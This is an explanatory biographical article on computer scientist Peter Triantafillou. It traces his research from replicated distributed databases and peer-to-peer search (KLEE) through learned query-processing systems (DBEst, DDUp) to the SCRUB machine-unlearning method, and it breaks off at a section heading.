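# Peter Triantafillou: from data systems research to machine unlearning at Warwick

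## Education, academic posts and work on distributed data systems

Peter Triantafillou is a professor of computer science at the University of Warwick in England. For about three decades he worked on data systems, the software that stores data on many machines, keeps it available when some fail and runs queries on it. Since 2023 he has published mainly on machine unlearning, the task of removing chosen data from a trained model.

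A database query is a request for particular records, or for a figure computed from them, such as the number of orders a shop shipped in March. A trained model is a program whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted using examples, until the program gives useful outputs for new inputs. Developers can easily delete a record from a database, but a trained model has no separate entry for each training example that they could delete. Machine unlearning means changing the model so that it behaves as if its developers had never used the chosen data, without training it again from the start.

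### Studies, posts and offices

Triantafillou did his graduate work in Canada. His 1988 master's thesis at the University of Western Ontario was on name management in internet systems, which is how a program finds a machine or service when it knows only its name. He took his doctorate at the University of Waterloo with a July 1991 thesis on replication, which means keeping several copies of the same data on different machines. According to his University of Warwick staff page, Waterloo's computer science department and Faculty of Mathematics nominated him for the gold medal for doctoral work.

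Warwick lists his earlier professorial posts without dates, but some can be dated from his papers. He was at Simon Fraser University in British Columbia in February 1994 and January 1995, and at the Technical University of Crete by April 1996. By 2005 he was at the University of Patras. He was still there in 2011, when he sat on the examining committee for Miliaraki's doctoral thesis in Athens, *Distributed filtering and dissemination of XML data in peer-to-peer systems*. He later became a professor at Glasgow and then at Warwick. He was also a visiting professor at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken in 2004–05 and 2012–13. Gerhard Weikum, who co-wrote much of his work on search, was based there.

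From 2018 to 2023 Triantafillou was a Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Over the same years he co-led the reproducibility effort of PVLDB, a leading database journal. Reviewers in that effort rerun the experiments behind published papers. He was general co-chair of the VLDB 2025 database conference in London, and he advises EPSRC, the UK research council for engineering and the physical sciences, on information and communication technologies. An earlier University of Warwick staff profile, also titled *Peter Triantafillou*, lists him as Head of Data Sciences in the computer science department when his group was building DBEst, which answers database queries from trained models.

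In 2016 Triantafillou, Yashar Moshfeghi and Frank Pollick won the best-paper award at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, for a study that had little to do with data systems. It used brain scans to examine what happens when a person needs information.

### Keeping copies usable when a network splits

Oki and Liskov write in *Viewstamped Replication* that replicating a service's information keeps the service usable when some copies are out of reach, for example after a crash. Replication becomes difficult when machines are still running but cannot exchange messages.

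Suppose a bank keeps an account balance of £100 on five machines, and a cable fault splits the network into a group of three and a group of two. Neither group can detect whether the other machines have failed or are still serving customers. If both groups keep accepting withdrawals, a customer can take out £80 in one city and £80 in another, and the bank will have conflicting records of the account when the cable is repaired. If both groups stop, the bank has paid for extra copies that didn't keep the account available.

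The usual answer is voting. Let r be the number of copies a program must reach in order to read, and w the number it must reach in order to write. With five copies, the rules are:

- r + w > 5, so that every read includes at least one copy with the latest write;
- 2w > 5, so that two groups can never both write.

With r = w = 3, the group of three can keep reading and writing while the group of two waits. With r = 2 and w = 4, both groups can read but neither can write. With r = 1 and w = 5, a read needs only one machine, but a single crashed machine blocks every write.

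Network splits are rare, but a voting system's protection against them slows reads even when nothing is wrong. Under r = 3, each read waits for the slowest of three replies, instead of the one reply it would need with a single copy. Triantafillou worked with D. J. Taylor at Waterloo to reduce this delay.

Triantafillou and Taylor (1990), in *A new paradigm for high availability and efficiency in replicated distributed databases*, aimed to match the speed of a system without replication while keeping the availability that copies bring. Their main method was to extend the location service, the directory in which a program looks up where its data is. This is close to the subject of Triantafillou's master's thesis. A program has to consult the directory anyway, so if the directory also tracks which copies are current, it can direct the program to one of them, and the read needs no vote.

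They also treated copies as a way to save time, which most research on replication did not. In *Using multiple replica classes to improve performance in distributed systems* (1991), they sorted copies into classes with different consistency requirements, so that a program could often use a nearby copy instead of fetching data from far away. Triantafillou and Taylor gave the fullest account of the directory approach in *The location-based paradigm for replication* (1995). They reported availability similar to that of voting, with delays similar to those of a single-copy system, or shorter ones where a program could use a local or nearby copy. The design also helps a machine recover independently after a crash, which they note is impossible with only one copy.

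They supported the method with a formal proof that it is correct and a detailed simulation comparing it with single-copy systems and rival protocols. The speed results are weaker evidence than the proof, because they depend on the failure rates and network delays the simulation's designers chose. A directory of this kind also faces part of the original problem. It has to survive the split itself, because a group of machines that cannot reach it cannot determine which copies are current.

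In *VELOS*, Triantafillou and Taylor (1996) addressed what happens after a split. Many protocols of the time restored availability by running special system transactions whenever a machine or a link failed or came back. These typically accessed every reachable copy of every data item. In a database of a million items with three reachable copies each, that meant three million accesses competing with customers' transactions for bandwidth and processor time. VELOS needs no such system transactions, yet it still guarantees one-copy serialisability, meaning that the results are the same as if all transactions had run one after another on a single copy. Triantafillou and Taylor also showed that its availability is optimal by a standard measure, and they presented the protocol as proof that high availability can be achieved with little overhead.

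At Simon Fraser, one of Triantafillou's students tested related ideas on working software. *Achieving Strong Consistency in a Replicated File System*, a thesis he supervised with Tiko Kameda, compared a prototype with NFS, a widely used network file system, and with a version of the prototype without replication. These comparisons made it possible to separate the overhead of keeping copies from that of keeping them consistent.

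In Crete he spent some years studying how video servers should arrange films on disks and tapes, and in what order they should read them, so that playback does not stall. By 1997 he was publishing on this with Weikum.

### Matching and counting in a peer-to-peer network

From about 2002 Triantafillou mainly studied peer-to-peer networks, in which machines share storage and computing work without a central server. Machines join and leave, and none has a full list of what the others hold, so even finding one item takes some organisation.

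With Ioannis Aekaterinidis he applied such networks to publish/subscribe systems, in which a subscriber registers a condition, say "company = ABC and price between 10 and 20", and the system forwards every published notice that meets it. A central server that compares each notice with each subscription becomes a bottleneck when there are millions of both. Their paper appeared in the proceedings of DEBS (2004), a workshop on event-based systems, and builds on Chord, a 2001 design that arranges machines on a ring of numbered positions. A hash function turns each data value into a position, and the next machine along the ring stores the value. Each machine also stores the addresses of a few others at doubling distances, so each hop roughly halves the distance a request still has to travel. In a ring of 1,000 machines, a request arrives in about ten hops or fewer.

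An ordinary hash function scatters neighbouring values all over the ring. That suits "company = ABC" but not a range of prices, because 10.01 and 10.02 end up on unrelated machines. Triantafillou and Aekaterinidis therefore placed ordered values on the ring in order. The system then works as follows:

1. A new subscription gets an identifier, which includes the number of conditions in it (two in the example).
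2. The system stores the identifier at the machine responsible for "ABC", and at every machine responsible for some price between 10 and 20.
3. A notice "ABC, 15" goes to the machine for "ABC" and to the machine for 15. Each returns its list of subscription identifiers.
4. A subscription matches if its identifier turns up in as many lists as it has conditions.

Publishing a notice takes one lookup for each value in it, but subscribing to a wide range involves many machines. If 100 machines share the prices from 0 to 100 evenly, a subscription to the range from 10 to 20 occupies about ten of them and one to the range from 0 to 80 about eighty, and all of them need another message when the subscriber cancels. Lookups of popular values also return long lists. The trade-off is worthwhile when notices greatly outnumber changes to subscriptions. Lo, in *Efficient Content-Based Publish/Subscribe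 Systems over Peer-to-Peer Networks*, likewise treats the way a system hashes subscriptions and notices to machines as the dominant factor in its performance.

Keeping values in order can also load machines unevenly. If half of all notices carry prices near 15, a handful of machines do half the work. In 2006, Triantafillou returned to replication with Theoni Pitoura and Nikos Ntarmos. They kept values in order on the ring and added extra copies of popular data to spread the load.

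In 2019 DEBS, by then a conference, named the 2004 paper the most influential of its year. It gave out six of these awards at once, one for each year from 2002 to 2007 (DEBS 2019). A subcommittee of the conference's steering committee chose the winners, according to Royal Holloway's *DEBS 2007 Most Influential Paper Award for Prof. Gregory Chockler* (2019). The paper had few competitors, since the 2004 proceedings contain 19 papers, but the subcommittee could look back on fifteen years of influence.

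Counting the different items in such a network is hard because many machines may hold copies of the same one. If forty machines hold the same song, adding up their totals counts it forty times. Ntarmos, Triantafillou and Weikum worked on this problem from 2006, using a statistical method called a hash sketch, which turns every item into a string of random-looking bits. About one item in 2^j gives a string that starts with j zeros, so if the longest run of zeros at the start of any string is ten, the network probably holds roughly 2^10, or about a thousand, different items. Duplicates produce the same string, so they don't affect the estimate. A single estimate is crude, so the method combines many, and the error falls with the square root of their number. They spread the sketch over the machines of the ring so that no single machine has to do all the counting.

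### KLEE: the best results from many machines

A search engine without a central server has a related problem. When a query has three words, a different machine may hold the index for each word. Each index lists documents with their scores for that word, highest first. The user wants the 20 documents whose three scores add up to the highest totals. Sending all three lists to one place wastes bandwidth because they can be enormous, while fetching entries one at a time takes too many round trips.

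The best earlier method, TPUT, which Cao and Wang published in 2004, always finishes in three rounds of messages. It relies on the fact that if a document's total over m lists is greater than T, at least one of its scores must be greater than T/m. So once the machine running the query has found 20 documents with totals of at least T, it can safely request only the entries above T/m from each list. But T/m gets smaller as queries get longer, until nearly every entry qualifies.

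In *KLEE*, Michel, Triantafillou and Weikum (2005) gave up the guarantee of an exact answer to reduce network traffic. Their method has four steps, one of which is optional.

**Exploration.** Each index machine sends its own top 20 and a summary of its list. The summary divides the scores into bands and gives the number of documents and the average score in each. It also includes a Bloom filter for each of the highest bands, which is a compact record of the documents in that band. The filter is a string of b bits, all 0 at first. To add a document, the machine applies h hash functions to its identifier and sets the h bits they select to 1. When a document is later checked against the filter, it is certainly absent if any of its bits is 0 and probably present if all are 1. With s documents in the filter, the chance of a false positive is about (1 − e^(−hs/b))^h. When a document has a score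 from one machine but not from another, the querying machine looks for it in the other's filters and fills in the average score of the band where it finds it. It then adds up each document's scores and takes the twentieth highest total as its estimate of T.

**Optimisation.** The querying machine works out whether a further round of filtering would save enough data to justify the wait.

In the optional candidate reduction step, each index machine hashes its candidates, the documents that score above T/m, into another string of bits and sends it to the querying machine. The querying machine compares the strings position by position and keeps only the positions that enough machines have marked.

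**Retrieval.** The index machines send the scores of the remaining candidates, and the querying machine computes the final ranking.

If the filled-in averages are too high, T will be too, and good documents will fall below the cut. The reduction step can also drop a document that belongs in the results. With T = 1.5 and three lists, the threshold is 0.5. A document with scores of 0.7, 0.45 and 0.45 totals 1.6, but only one machine marks it, so a rule that requires two marks excludes it.

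The optimisation step rests on a short calculation. Suppose each of m machines marks a fraction p of the positions at random. The chance that a position gets at least R marks is then

P = Σ C(m, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(m − i), summed from i = R to m.

Michel, Triantafillou and Weikum multiply the number of candidates by P to predict how many will remain. For five machines, p = 0.1 and R = 3, this gives about 0.9%. The prediction is too optimistic even on its own assumptions. A machine only sends documents at positions it has marked itself, so such a position needs only two more marks from the other four machines. The probability of that is about 5.2%. The saving is still large, and the error does not affect the experimental results, which are based on byte counts.

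Those experiments used real collections. The first was 1.25 million pages from US government websites, with 50 queries of up to five words. The second used the same pages, but added related terms to the queries, making them as long as 18 words. The third was a film database with about 375,000 titles. The team also built a truncated version of TPUT that skips the last round and accepts some missing scores. Each entry below gives the data sent, the total time for the set of queries, and recall (the share of the true top 20 that the method found).

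| Method | Government pages | Same pages, longer queries | Film database |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUT (exact) | 1.5 MB, 185 s, 100% | 70.0 MB, 2,347 s, 100% | 16.2 MB, 1,149 s, 100% |
| Truncated TPUT | 0.6 MB, 31 s, 89% | 19.2 MB, 96 s, 91% | 8.4 MB, 92 s, 73% |
| KLEE without reduction | 0.7 MB, 28 s, 90% | 16.7 MB, 88 s, 83% | 8.6 MB, 93 s, 70% |
| KLEE with reduction | 0.4 MB, 40 s, 90% | 7.9 MB, 57 s, 79% | 2.8 MB, 34 s, 69% |

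On the longer queries, full KLEE sent about a ninth as much data as TPUT and finished about 40 times faster. But most of the time saved comes from accepting an approximate answer. Truncated TPUT, which has none of KLEE's summaries or filters, cut the time from 2,347 seconds to 96 and found more of the right documents than KLEE did. KLEE's additions mainly save bandwidth. On the two harder sets, it sent less than half as much data as truncated TPUT. On the short queries, the extra round of messages made KLEE slower, at 40 seconds against 28.

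A recall of 69% means that about six of the 20 films were wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of small penalties. In the paper's defence, the wrong films were nearly as good, with an average score error of about 3% of the twentieth-best total. That defence is reasonable for web search, where the scores are already rough, but weaker for anyone who needs the actual top 20. The times also come from a model of the network, with all processes on one server and an assumed 150 milliseconds per round trip.

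Sebastian Michel wrote his doctoral thesis, *Top-k Aggregation Queries in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2007), on this kind of query, and Weikum and Triantafillou were among his examiners. All three then worked with Neumann, Bender and colleagues on *Distributed top-k aggregation queries at large*, which describes ways to speed up both TPUT and KLEE, such as merging lists in a tree instead of sending everything to one machine.

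Much of this work was part of MINERVA, a peer-to-peer web search engine that Triantafillou built with Weikum's group in Saarbrücken. Such an engine has to choose which of thousands of machines to query before it can rank any results. A machine with many pages on "Java" and many on "coffee" may have none on both, so statistics for single words mislead. The group's paper on using words that occur together to choose better machines was named best paper, out of more than 500 submissions, at the 2006 CIKM conference on information and knowledge management.

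## Learned databases: answering queries from models and keeping them up to date

KLEE saved network traffic by returning approximate results. From 2015 Triantafillou explored a similar trade-off inside a single database, where most of the work is reading rows. The average value of last spring's orders, for example, depends on how many orders fall on each date and how their value varies with the date. Both usually follow patterns that a small trained model can capture, so the database can often estimate the answer without reading the table. Returning a quick estimate instead of reading every row is called approximate query processing, and a database in which a trained model does part of the work is called a learned database.

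### Learning from past queries

In his first work of this kind, at Glasgow between 2015 and 2017, Triantafillou and Christos Anagnostopoulos trained models on queries that people had already run. Each past query is one training example, with the bounds of its range as the input and its exact answer as the output. Suppose one query counted 4,000 orders between £10 and £20, and another counted 4,400 between £12 and £22. A regression model, which fits a curve to known inputs and outputs, might then estimate that there are about 4,200 orders between £11 and £21.

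Such a model needs only the log, so an analyst can use it without scanning the data again. Savva, Anagnostopoulos and Triantafillou (2020) later presented the query-driven approach in *ML-AQP* as a cheap alternative for organisations that rent computing from cloud providers. Its weakness is that the log may not cover all of the data. If nobody has ever asked about orders above £500, for example, the model has no examples from that range to learn from.

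In *Data-Less Big Data Analytics (Towards Intelligent Data Analytics Systems)*, Triantafillou (2018) started from the premise that existing analytics systems were not fit for purpose and envisioned successors built around "data-less" analytics. The name is slightly overstated, because a model still needs data to train on, and the system he worked on next passes a query to an ordinary database when it has no suitable model.

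### DBEst: counts, sums and averages by integration

At Warwick, Triantafillou and Qingzhi Ma built DBEst, which they presented in a 2019 paper. It trains models on the table itself, so they can answer questions about ranges that nobody has asked about before. A typical query asks for the average of a column y over the rows where another column, x, lies between a and b. For each pair of columns that people query often, DBEst draws a random sample of rows, trains two models on it and deletes the sample.

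The density model D(x) describes how the rows are spread over the values of x. The total area under its curve is 1, so the area between a and b is the share of rows in that range. The regression model R(x) predicts y from x. For a table of N rows, the formulas are:

- COUNT ≈ N · ∫ D(x) dx
- AVG ≈ ∫ D(x) R(x) dx ÷ ∫ D(x) dx
- SUM ≈ N · ∫ D(x) R(x) dx

All the integrals run from a to b. If a table has one million rows and x is spread evenly from 0 to 100, then D(x) = 1/100. Let R(x) = 2x. For the range from 20 to 30, the integral of D is 0.1, which gives a count of 100,000. The integral of 2x/100 is (900 − 400)/100 = 5, so the average is 5/0.1 = 50 and the sum is 5,000,000.

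DBEst also estimates percentiles and variances, but its formula for the variance of y uses only the variance of R(x), which leaves out how far individual rows lie from the curve. In the example, R(x) runs evenly from 40 to 60 and has a variance of about 33. If the rows also scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of 10, the true variance is about 133. This omission doesn't affect counts, which don't involve y, and it matters little for sums and averages, where the scatter largely cancels out.

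Ma and Triantafillou compared DBEst with VerdictDB, an engine that answers queries from stored samples. With samples of 10,000 rows from TPC-DS, a standard benchmark of artificial retail data, DBEst's average error was 5.3% and VerdictDB's was above 10%. DBEst answered in less than 0.02 seconds on a single thread, while VerdictDB took about 0.33 seconds on twelve cores. DBEst's models took up 0.19 MB, compared with 1.7 MB for VerdictDB's sample. With samples of 100,000 rows, DBEst was still more than three times as fast but only slightly more accurate on this benchmark.

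That pattern makes sense because a range covering 0.1% of a table contains only about ten rows of a 10,000-row sample. An engine that works from the sample has to estimate from those ten, while a fitted curve also uses the rows on either side of the range. Larger samples remove most of the curve's advantage.

The tests on real data are less demanding than their size suggests. One used hourly readings from a power plant, which Ma and Triantafillou scaled up from 9,568 rows to 2.6 billion. DBEst's error was 3.5% with the smaller sample of 10,000 rows, but that sample had about as many rows as the original dataset, so the result is little evidence of how DBEst would perform on billions of rows that really differ.

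DBEst also has practical limits. Someone has to know in advance which columns people will query together. Unlike sampling engines, it can't guarantee a limit on the error before it answers. A query for sales by shop needs separate models for every shop. A set of 500 took up 97 MB, although DBEst still answered such a query in under 0.8 seconds, about ten times faster than VerdictDB.

Ma, Shanghooshabad and colleagues designed DBEst++ to handle many groups, described it in *Learned Approximate Query Processing* (2020), and presented it at a conference in January 2021. It keeps the same integrals but replaces both kinds of model with mixture density networks, which are neural networks that output a weighted sum of bell curves. One network can serve all the groups. Each category, such as a city, enters the network as a list of numbers called a word embedding. Cities whose rows look alike in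 other columns get similar lists, so what the network learns about Toronto also helps with New York. On the 10 GB version of TPC-DS, the error on counts was 1.5% with embeddings, compared with 3.3% and 3.7% with two simpler encodings.

DBEst++ had an overall error of 1.1% on that benchmark, against 1.4% for DeepDB, a rival learned system, and 2.0% for VerdictDB. Its models took up 83 KB, compared with 163 MB for DeepDB's. The comparison is uneven because DeepDB's model covered every column and could answer many more kinds of query. When Ma and colleagues trained DeepDB on the same columns as DBEst++, its model shrank to 1.3 MB and its error fell to 1.3%. Queries with very large numbers of groups remained difficult. With more than 50,000 groups and a sample of 2.5 million rows, DBEst++ had an error of 11.9% on counts, and it needed exact row counts for each group to reduce that to 5.2%.

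### DDUp: when the new rows look different

When a shop adds orders every day, a model trained on its orders table in January gradually stops matching the data. Ma and colleagues tried fine-tuning, or training the existing model a little further on the new rows. Errors rose at first because the network lost what it had learned from the old rows, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. They avoided this by cutting the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, to a hundredth. However, their new rows came from the same table as the old ones. They expected rows with a very different pattern to be much harder to handle and left them for future work.

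Triantafillou and his then doctoral student Meghdad Kurmanji took up that harder case in *Detect, Distill and Update* (2023). It concerns out-of-distribution data, which is new data whose statistical pattern differs from that of the data a model was trained on. They measured accuracy on counts by q-error, the larger of the estimate and the true count divided by the smaller, so a perfect estimate scores 1. If the true count is 100, estimates of 50 and 200 both have a q-error of 2.

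On Forest, a dataset of 581,000 rows, DBEst++ started with a 95th-percentile q-error of 2, meaning that 95% of its estimates were within a factor of two of the true answer. Fine-tuning on out-of-distribution rows raised this to 63, even with a reduced learning rate. If the rate is reduced far enough, the model barely learns the new rows. The other simple option is to retrain from scratch on the old and new rows together. This took about 1.5 hours on the same dataset with a 40-core processor for Naru, a neural network that predicts how many rows a query will match.

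Kurmanji and Triantafillou's method, DDUp, first checks whether the new rows differ enough from the old ones to matter. It uses the model's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Before any new rows arrive, DDUp draws many random samples of old rows, computes the model's average loss on each and takes the standard deviation of these averages. When a batch arrives, DDUp computes the average loss on a sample of it. If that differs from the old average by more than two standard deviations, DDUp treats the batch as out-of-distribution. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged or fine-tunes it gently.

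The slow part, which runs in advance, took up to about seven minutes in their tests, while checking a batch never took more than ten seconds. In batches of 2,000 rows, the check made no mistakes with Naru. With DBEst++ on the Census dataset, it flagged 15% of ordinary batches, well above the 5% that the threshold implies, and missed 1% of altered ones. False alarms are the less serious error, since each leads only to an unnecessary update.

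If the batch is out-of-distribution, DDUp updates the model by knowledge distillation, which trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. The current model is the teacher, and the student starts as a copy of it. The student trains on the new rows and on a small sample of old rows, called the transfer set. On the transfer set, training also keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's. The teacher's outputs contain more information than the rows, because a row holds one value in each column while Naru gives a probability for every possible value. After the update, the student becomes the teacher for the next batch.

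The student is trained to minimise

α · mean over tr of [λ · L_d(f_s(x), f_t(x)) + (1 − λ) · L(f_s(x))] + (1 − α) · mean over up of L(f_s(x)).

Here f_s is the student, f_t is the teacher, tr is the sample of old rows, and up is the batch of new ones. L is the ordinary training loss, L_d measures the gap between the two models' outputs, and λ sets the weight given to that gap.

The December 2022 preprint describes α as the weight of the new data, but its formula applies α to the old sample. Kurmanji and Triantafillou set α to the size of the new batch divided by the size of the original table. For a batch 1% the size of the table, the formula as written gives the new data 99% of the weight, which would make the forgetting that DDUp is meant to prevent more likely. The formula probably swaps the two weights. Kurmanji and Triantafillou have released their code, so anyone rebuilding the method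 can check it.

### How well the updates worked

Kurmanji and Triantafillou tested DDUp on DBEst++, on Naru and on TVAE, a network that generates artificial rows. The four main datasets ranged from 49,000 to 11.6 million rows, and they used two more to test queries across joined tables. They evaluated each model with 2,000 random queries. To make out-of-distribution rows, they copied a table, sorted every column separately and randomly sampled 20% of the rows. Sorting keeps each column's values but completely changes the links between columns, a more abrupt change than most real databases undergo. In a table of staff, for example, the youngest person would end up with the lowest salary and the shortest service.

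Fine-tuning did badly on these rows, but it isn't the toughest rival. On Forest, simply leaving DBEst++ alone kept its 95th-percentile q-error at 2, the same as with DDUp. The new rows changed the true answers to only 32% of the DBEst++ queries and 9% of the Naru queries, so an outdated model still did well on most of them. The benefit of DDUp shows up when the queries are split by whether their answers changed. These are the 99th-percentile q-errors on Forest:

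| Method | DBEst++, changed answers | DBEst++, unchanged answers | Naru, changed answers | Naru, unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 18.3 | 2.2 | 191.5 | 4.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.7 | 590.6 | 5.3 | 163.8 |
| DDUp | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 | 6.0 |

DDUp was the only one of the three that did well on both kinds of query. It lost a little accuracy on the unchanged ones, which is why an outdated Naru model looks slightly better than an updated one when all the queries are pooled. Distillation contributed to the result, since training on the old sample and the new rows without a teacher gave larger errors.

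Retraining from scratch was often more accurate than DDUp. For sums on Forest, the average error was 10% after retraining and 16% after DDUp. DDUp was more accurate on some tests, including DBEst++'s sums on the vehicle-registration dataset DMV, though both errors there were too large to be useful (85% for DDUp and 110% for retraining). DDUp was 1.6 to 5 times as fast as retraining when the batch was 20% of a single table, and 4 to 9.6 times as fast when it was 5%. The largest speed-up, 18 times, came from adding the last part of a joined film database.

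DDUp works only with neural networks, and it assumes that every new value lies within the range already seen in its column, so it doesn't cover data from a shop's first branch in a new city. It handles only insertions. Kurmanji and Triantafillou noted that deletions remained to be studied.

### Changing data in 2025 and 2026

At least twelve later papers at the main database conferences cite Kurmanji and Triantafillou, but the problem is still largely unsolved. *NeurBench* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that alters a database by a chosen amount of drift, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues tested several learned components, including query optimisers, which choose how to carry out a query, and indexes, which predict where a record is stored. Both got slower as the data changed. Periodic retraining restored the optimisers' lead over PostgreSQL, a conventional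 database, and Zhao and colleagues consider it viable if the change is gradual and there is enough computing power. Their prototype, which picks the most suitable of several trained optimisers for each query, beat PostgreSQL by 15% at a drift of 0.5 without retraining. The B+-tree, a conventional index with no trained model, kept a fairly stable speed throughout.

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Adaptation to Concept Drift for Learned Database Operations*, avoid updating the model. Their system, FLAIR, keeps a list of recent queries with their true answers and gives it to the model along with each new query. They first train the model on many artificial datasets so that it can infer the current pattern from the list. This method suits row-count estimates for planning, because the database gets the true count anyway when it runs the query. It is less suited to approximate query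 processing, where the purpose is to avoid computing the true answer.

Zhu and colleagues included DDUp in their tests. They argue that distillation limits forgetting but can also pass the teacher model's old errors to the student model. They found that DDUp did worse than fine-tuning when data drifted gradually over a long period. On STATS, a database from a question-and-answer site, the geometric mean q-error under severe change was 11.0 for DDUp, 5.0 for fine-tuning and 5.5 for FLAIR.

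This is nearly the reverse of what Kurmanji and Triantafillou found, and differences in test design probably explain much of it. In their experiments all the old rows stayed in the table, so it helped to retain what the model had learned from them. Zhu and colleagues altered 60% of the data in the severe case and added random insertions, deletions and replacements, two of which DDUp was not designed to handle. DDUp still did much better on the hardest queries in one of their tests, on a film database under severe change, where its 95th-percentile q-error was 203, against 4,827 for FLAIR and 5,168 for fine-tuning.

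## The move to machine unlearning with Meghdad Kurmanji

DDUp could update a model with new rows but couldn't make it forget deleted ones. In their December 2022 preprint, Kurmanji and Triantafillou linked this gap to machine unlearning, which other researchers were already studying, mostly for privacy. They called unlearning for databases "a formidable task of its own" and left it for future work.

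Less than three months later, on 20 February 2023, they and Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind released a preprint on SCRUB, an unlearning method for image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. DDUp may have led to SCRUB, but this is inferred from the order of the papers, and the SCRUB paper does not cite DDUp. Both methods do use knowledge distillation, however, and later in 2023 the same three researchers worked on deletions in databases.

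Kurmanji had worked with image models before. His CV from the end of his doctorate lists a master's dissertation on recognising hand gestures and a later system that counted a retail chain's customers from video. He was Peter Triantafillou's doctoral student at Warwick from October 2020 to January 2024. His thesis, *Adaptability of ML-Based Database Systems*, received one of three honourable mentions for the 2025 Jim Gray award for database dissertations, according to SIGMOD Record's *SIGMOD Officers, Committees, and Awardees*.

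He then spent two years as a researcher at Cambridge, where he co-wrote *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025). The paper argues that laws such as the EU's AI Act could create new uses for unlearning if researchers close the gaps between what current methods can do and what those uses require. In 2026, Kurmanji joined the health-data company IQVIA, where he trains models on patients' medical histories.

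### How SCRUB works

Some earlier unlearning methods estimated the weights (a model's internal numbers) that retraining from scratch would have produced. Two of the best known were impractical on large datasets because the computation they required grew with the square of the number of training examples. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), Kurmanji, Peter Triantafillou and colleagues wanted a faster method and accepted that they could not prove how well it forgets.

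As in DDUp, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, the original model. But here training keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's only on the retain set, the pictures the student may still rely on, and moves them away from the teacher's on the forget set, the pictures to be removed.

SCRUB measures the distance between two outputs by their KL divergence. For each category, it divides the teacher's probability by the student's, takes the logarithm and multiplies it by the teacher's probability. The divergence is the sum of the results. Suppose the teacher gives a picture a probability of 0.9 of showing a cat and 0.1 of showing a dog, while the student gives 0.5 to each. The divergence is

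0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

If the picture is in the retain set, this 0.37 is a penalty. If it is in the forget set, it is a gain. The full objective, which training minimises, is

(α/N_r) · Σ d(x) over the retain set + (γ/N_r) · Σ l(x, y) over the retain set − (1/N_f) · Σ d(x) over the forget set.

Here d is the divergence for picture x, and l is the ordinary training loss, which penalises the student for missing the correct label y. N_r and N_f are the numbers of pictures in the two sets, and α and γ are weights that the user chooses.

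The gain has no upper limit. A student that reverses the teacher's answer, giving the cat 0.1 and the dog 0.9, gains about 1.76. So the objective rewards the student for being confidently wrong about a forgotten picture, although a model that had never seen the picture might well recognise it.

Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the last term on its own, but the student also got worse on the retain set. When they trained on all three terms together, the two aims interfered and the loss swung up and down. They settled on alternating between the two aims. The student makes one pass through the forget set, moving away from the teacher, then one through the retain set, moving back towards it. After several rounds, it can make a few extra passes through the retain set to repair any damage. The researchers describe these extra passes as important, but their settings include none in six of the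 twelve experiments listed.

### Three meanings of forgetting

Kurmanji and colleagues argued that what counts as successful forgetting depends on why someone wants the data removed. They tested three uses:

- To remove a bias, the model should get the forget set wrong as often as possible, because its labels represent behaviour that nobody wants.
- If the forget set consists of mislabelled pictures, the model should stop confusing the categories involved.
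- For privacy, the model should treat forgotten pictures just as it treats pictures it has never seen.

The tests used two collections of small pictures, 32 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and Lacuna-10 has the faces of ten celebrities. CIFAR-5 is a smaller version of CIFAR-10, with five classes and 100 training pictures in each. The results below are for ResNet-18, one of two image networks in the study. The first and last columns show results for a forget set of 100 pictures from one CIFAR-10 class.

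| Method | Error on forgotten pictures | Error on two mislabelled classes (CIFAR-5) | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 56.0% | 65.3% |
| Retraining from scratch | 29.7% | 24.0% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0% | 52.0% | 64.0% |
| NegGrad+ | 53.7% | 47.5% | 66.7% |
| Retraining the last layers | 23.7% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| SCRUB | 70.3% | 19.0% | 78.0% |

Fine-tuning here uses only the retain set. NegGrad+ also trains in reverse on the forget set, raising the loss there instead of lowering it. (The SCRUB paper calls this method NegGrad, a name that the later database study uses for the reversed training alone.)

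**Bias.** SCRUB had the highest error on the forgotten pictures, and its error on new pictures rose only from 17.4% to 18.0%. When the forget set was a whole CIFAR-10 class, SCRUB misclassified every picture in it. It was less effective on faces. With 100 pictures of one celebrity to forget, it misclassified 4.7% of them, compared with 13.0% for NegGrad+, although NegGrad+ did more damage to the rest of the model. These experiments only loosely represent bias removal, because the forgotten pictures were ordinary ones with correct labels. The results show that SCRUB can suppress chosen answers, but there was no actual bias to remove.

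In CIFAR-5, the team swapped the labels of 50 pictures in each of two classes, trained a model on the result and then put the 100 mislabelled pictures in the forget set. SCRUB cut the error on the two classes from 56.0% to 19.0%, while the next-best method, NTK, cut it to 37.5%.

SCRUB also beat retraining, which is odd because unlearning is meant to approximate retraining. Moving away from a wrong label may give the student information about the right one, which a retrained model never gets. But SCRUB did worse than retraining on the other network, All-CNN, where its error was 26.0%, against 19.0% for retraining. On ResNet, it also did slightly worse on a narrower measure, the number of test pictures that the model assigned to the other of the two classes, which was 19.7 for SCRUB and 18.3 for retraining. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

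Models usually do better on pictures they were trained on, which threatens privacy because an attacker can use a model's behaviour to work out which pictures those were. This is called a membership inference attack. To test for it, Kurmanji and colleagues trained a simple attacker to separate forgotten pictures from unseen pictures of the same class, using only the model's loss on each. The ideal accuracy for the attacker is 50%, which is no better than guessing.

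The attacker was right 65.3% of the time before unlearning and 78.0% after SCRUB, so in this test SCRUB made the forgotten pictures more exposed. The reason is in the first column of the table. A retrained model gets only 29.7% of these pictures wrong, because it has learned what the class looks like from the retain set, while SCRUB gets 70.3% wrong. If a model recognises most pictures of dogs but fails badly on one clear picture of a dog, an attacker can guess that somebody asked for that picture to be removed.

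### The rewind

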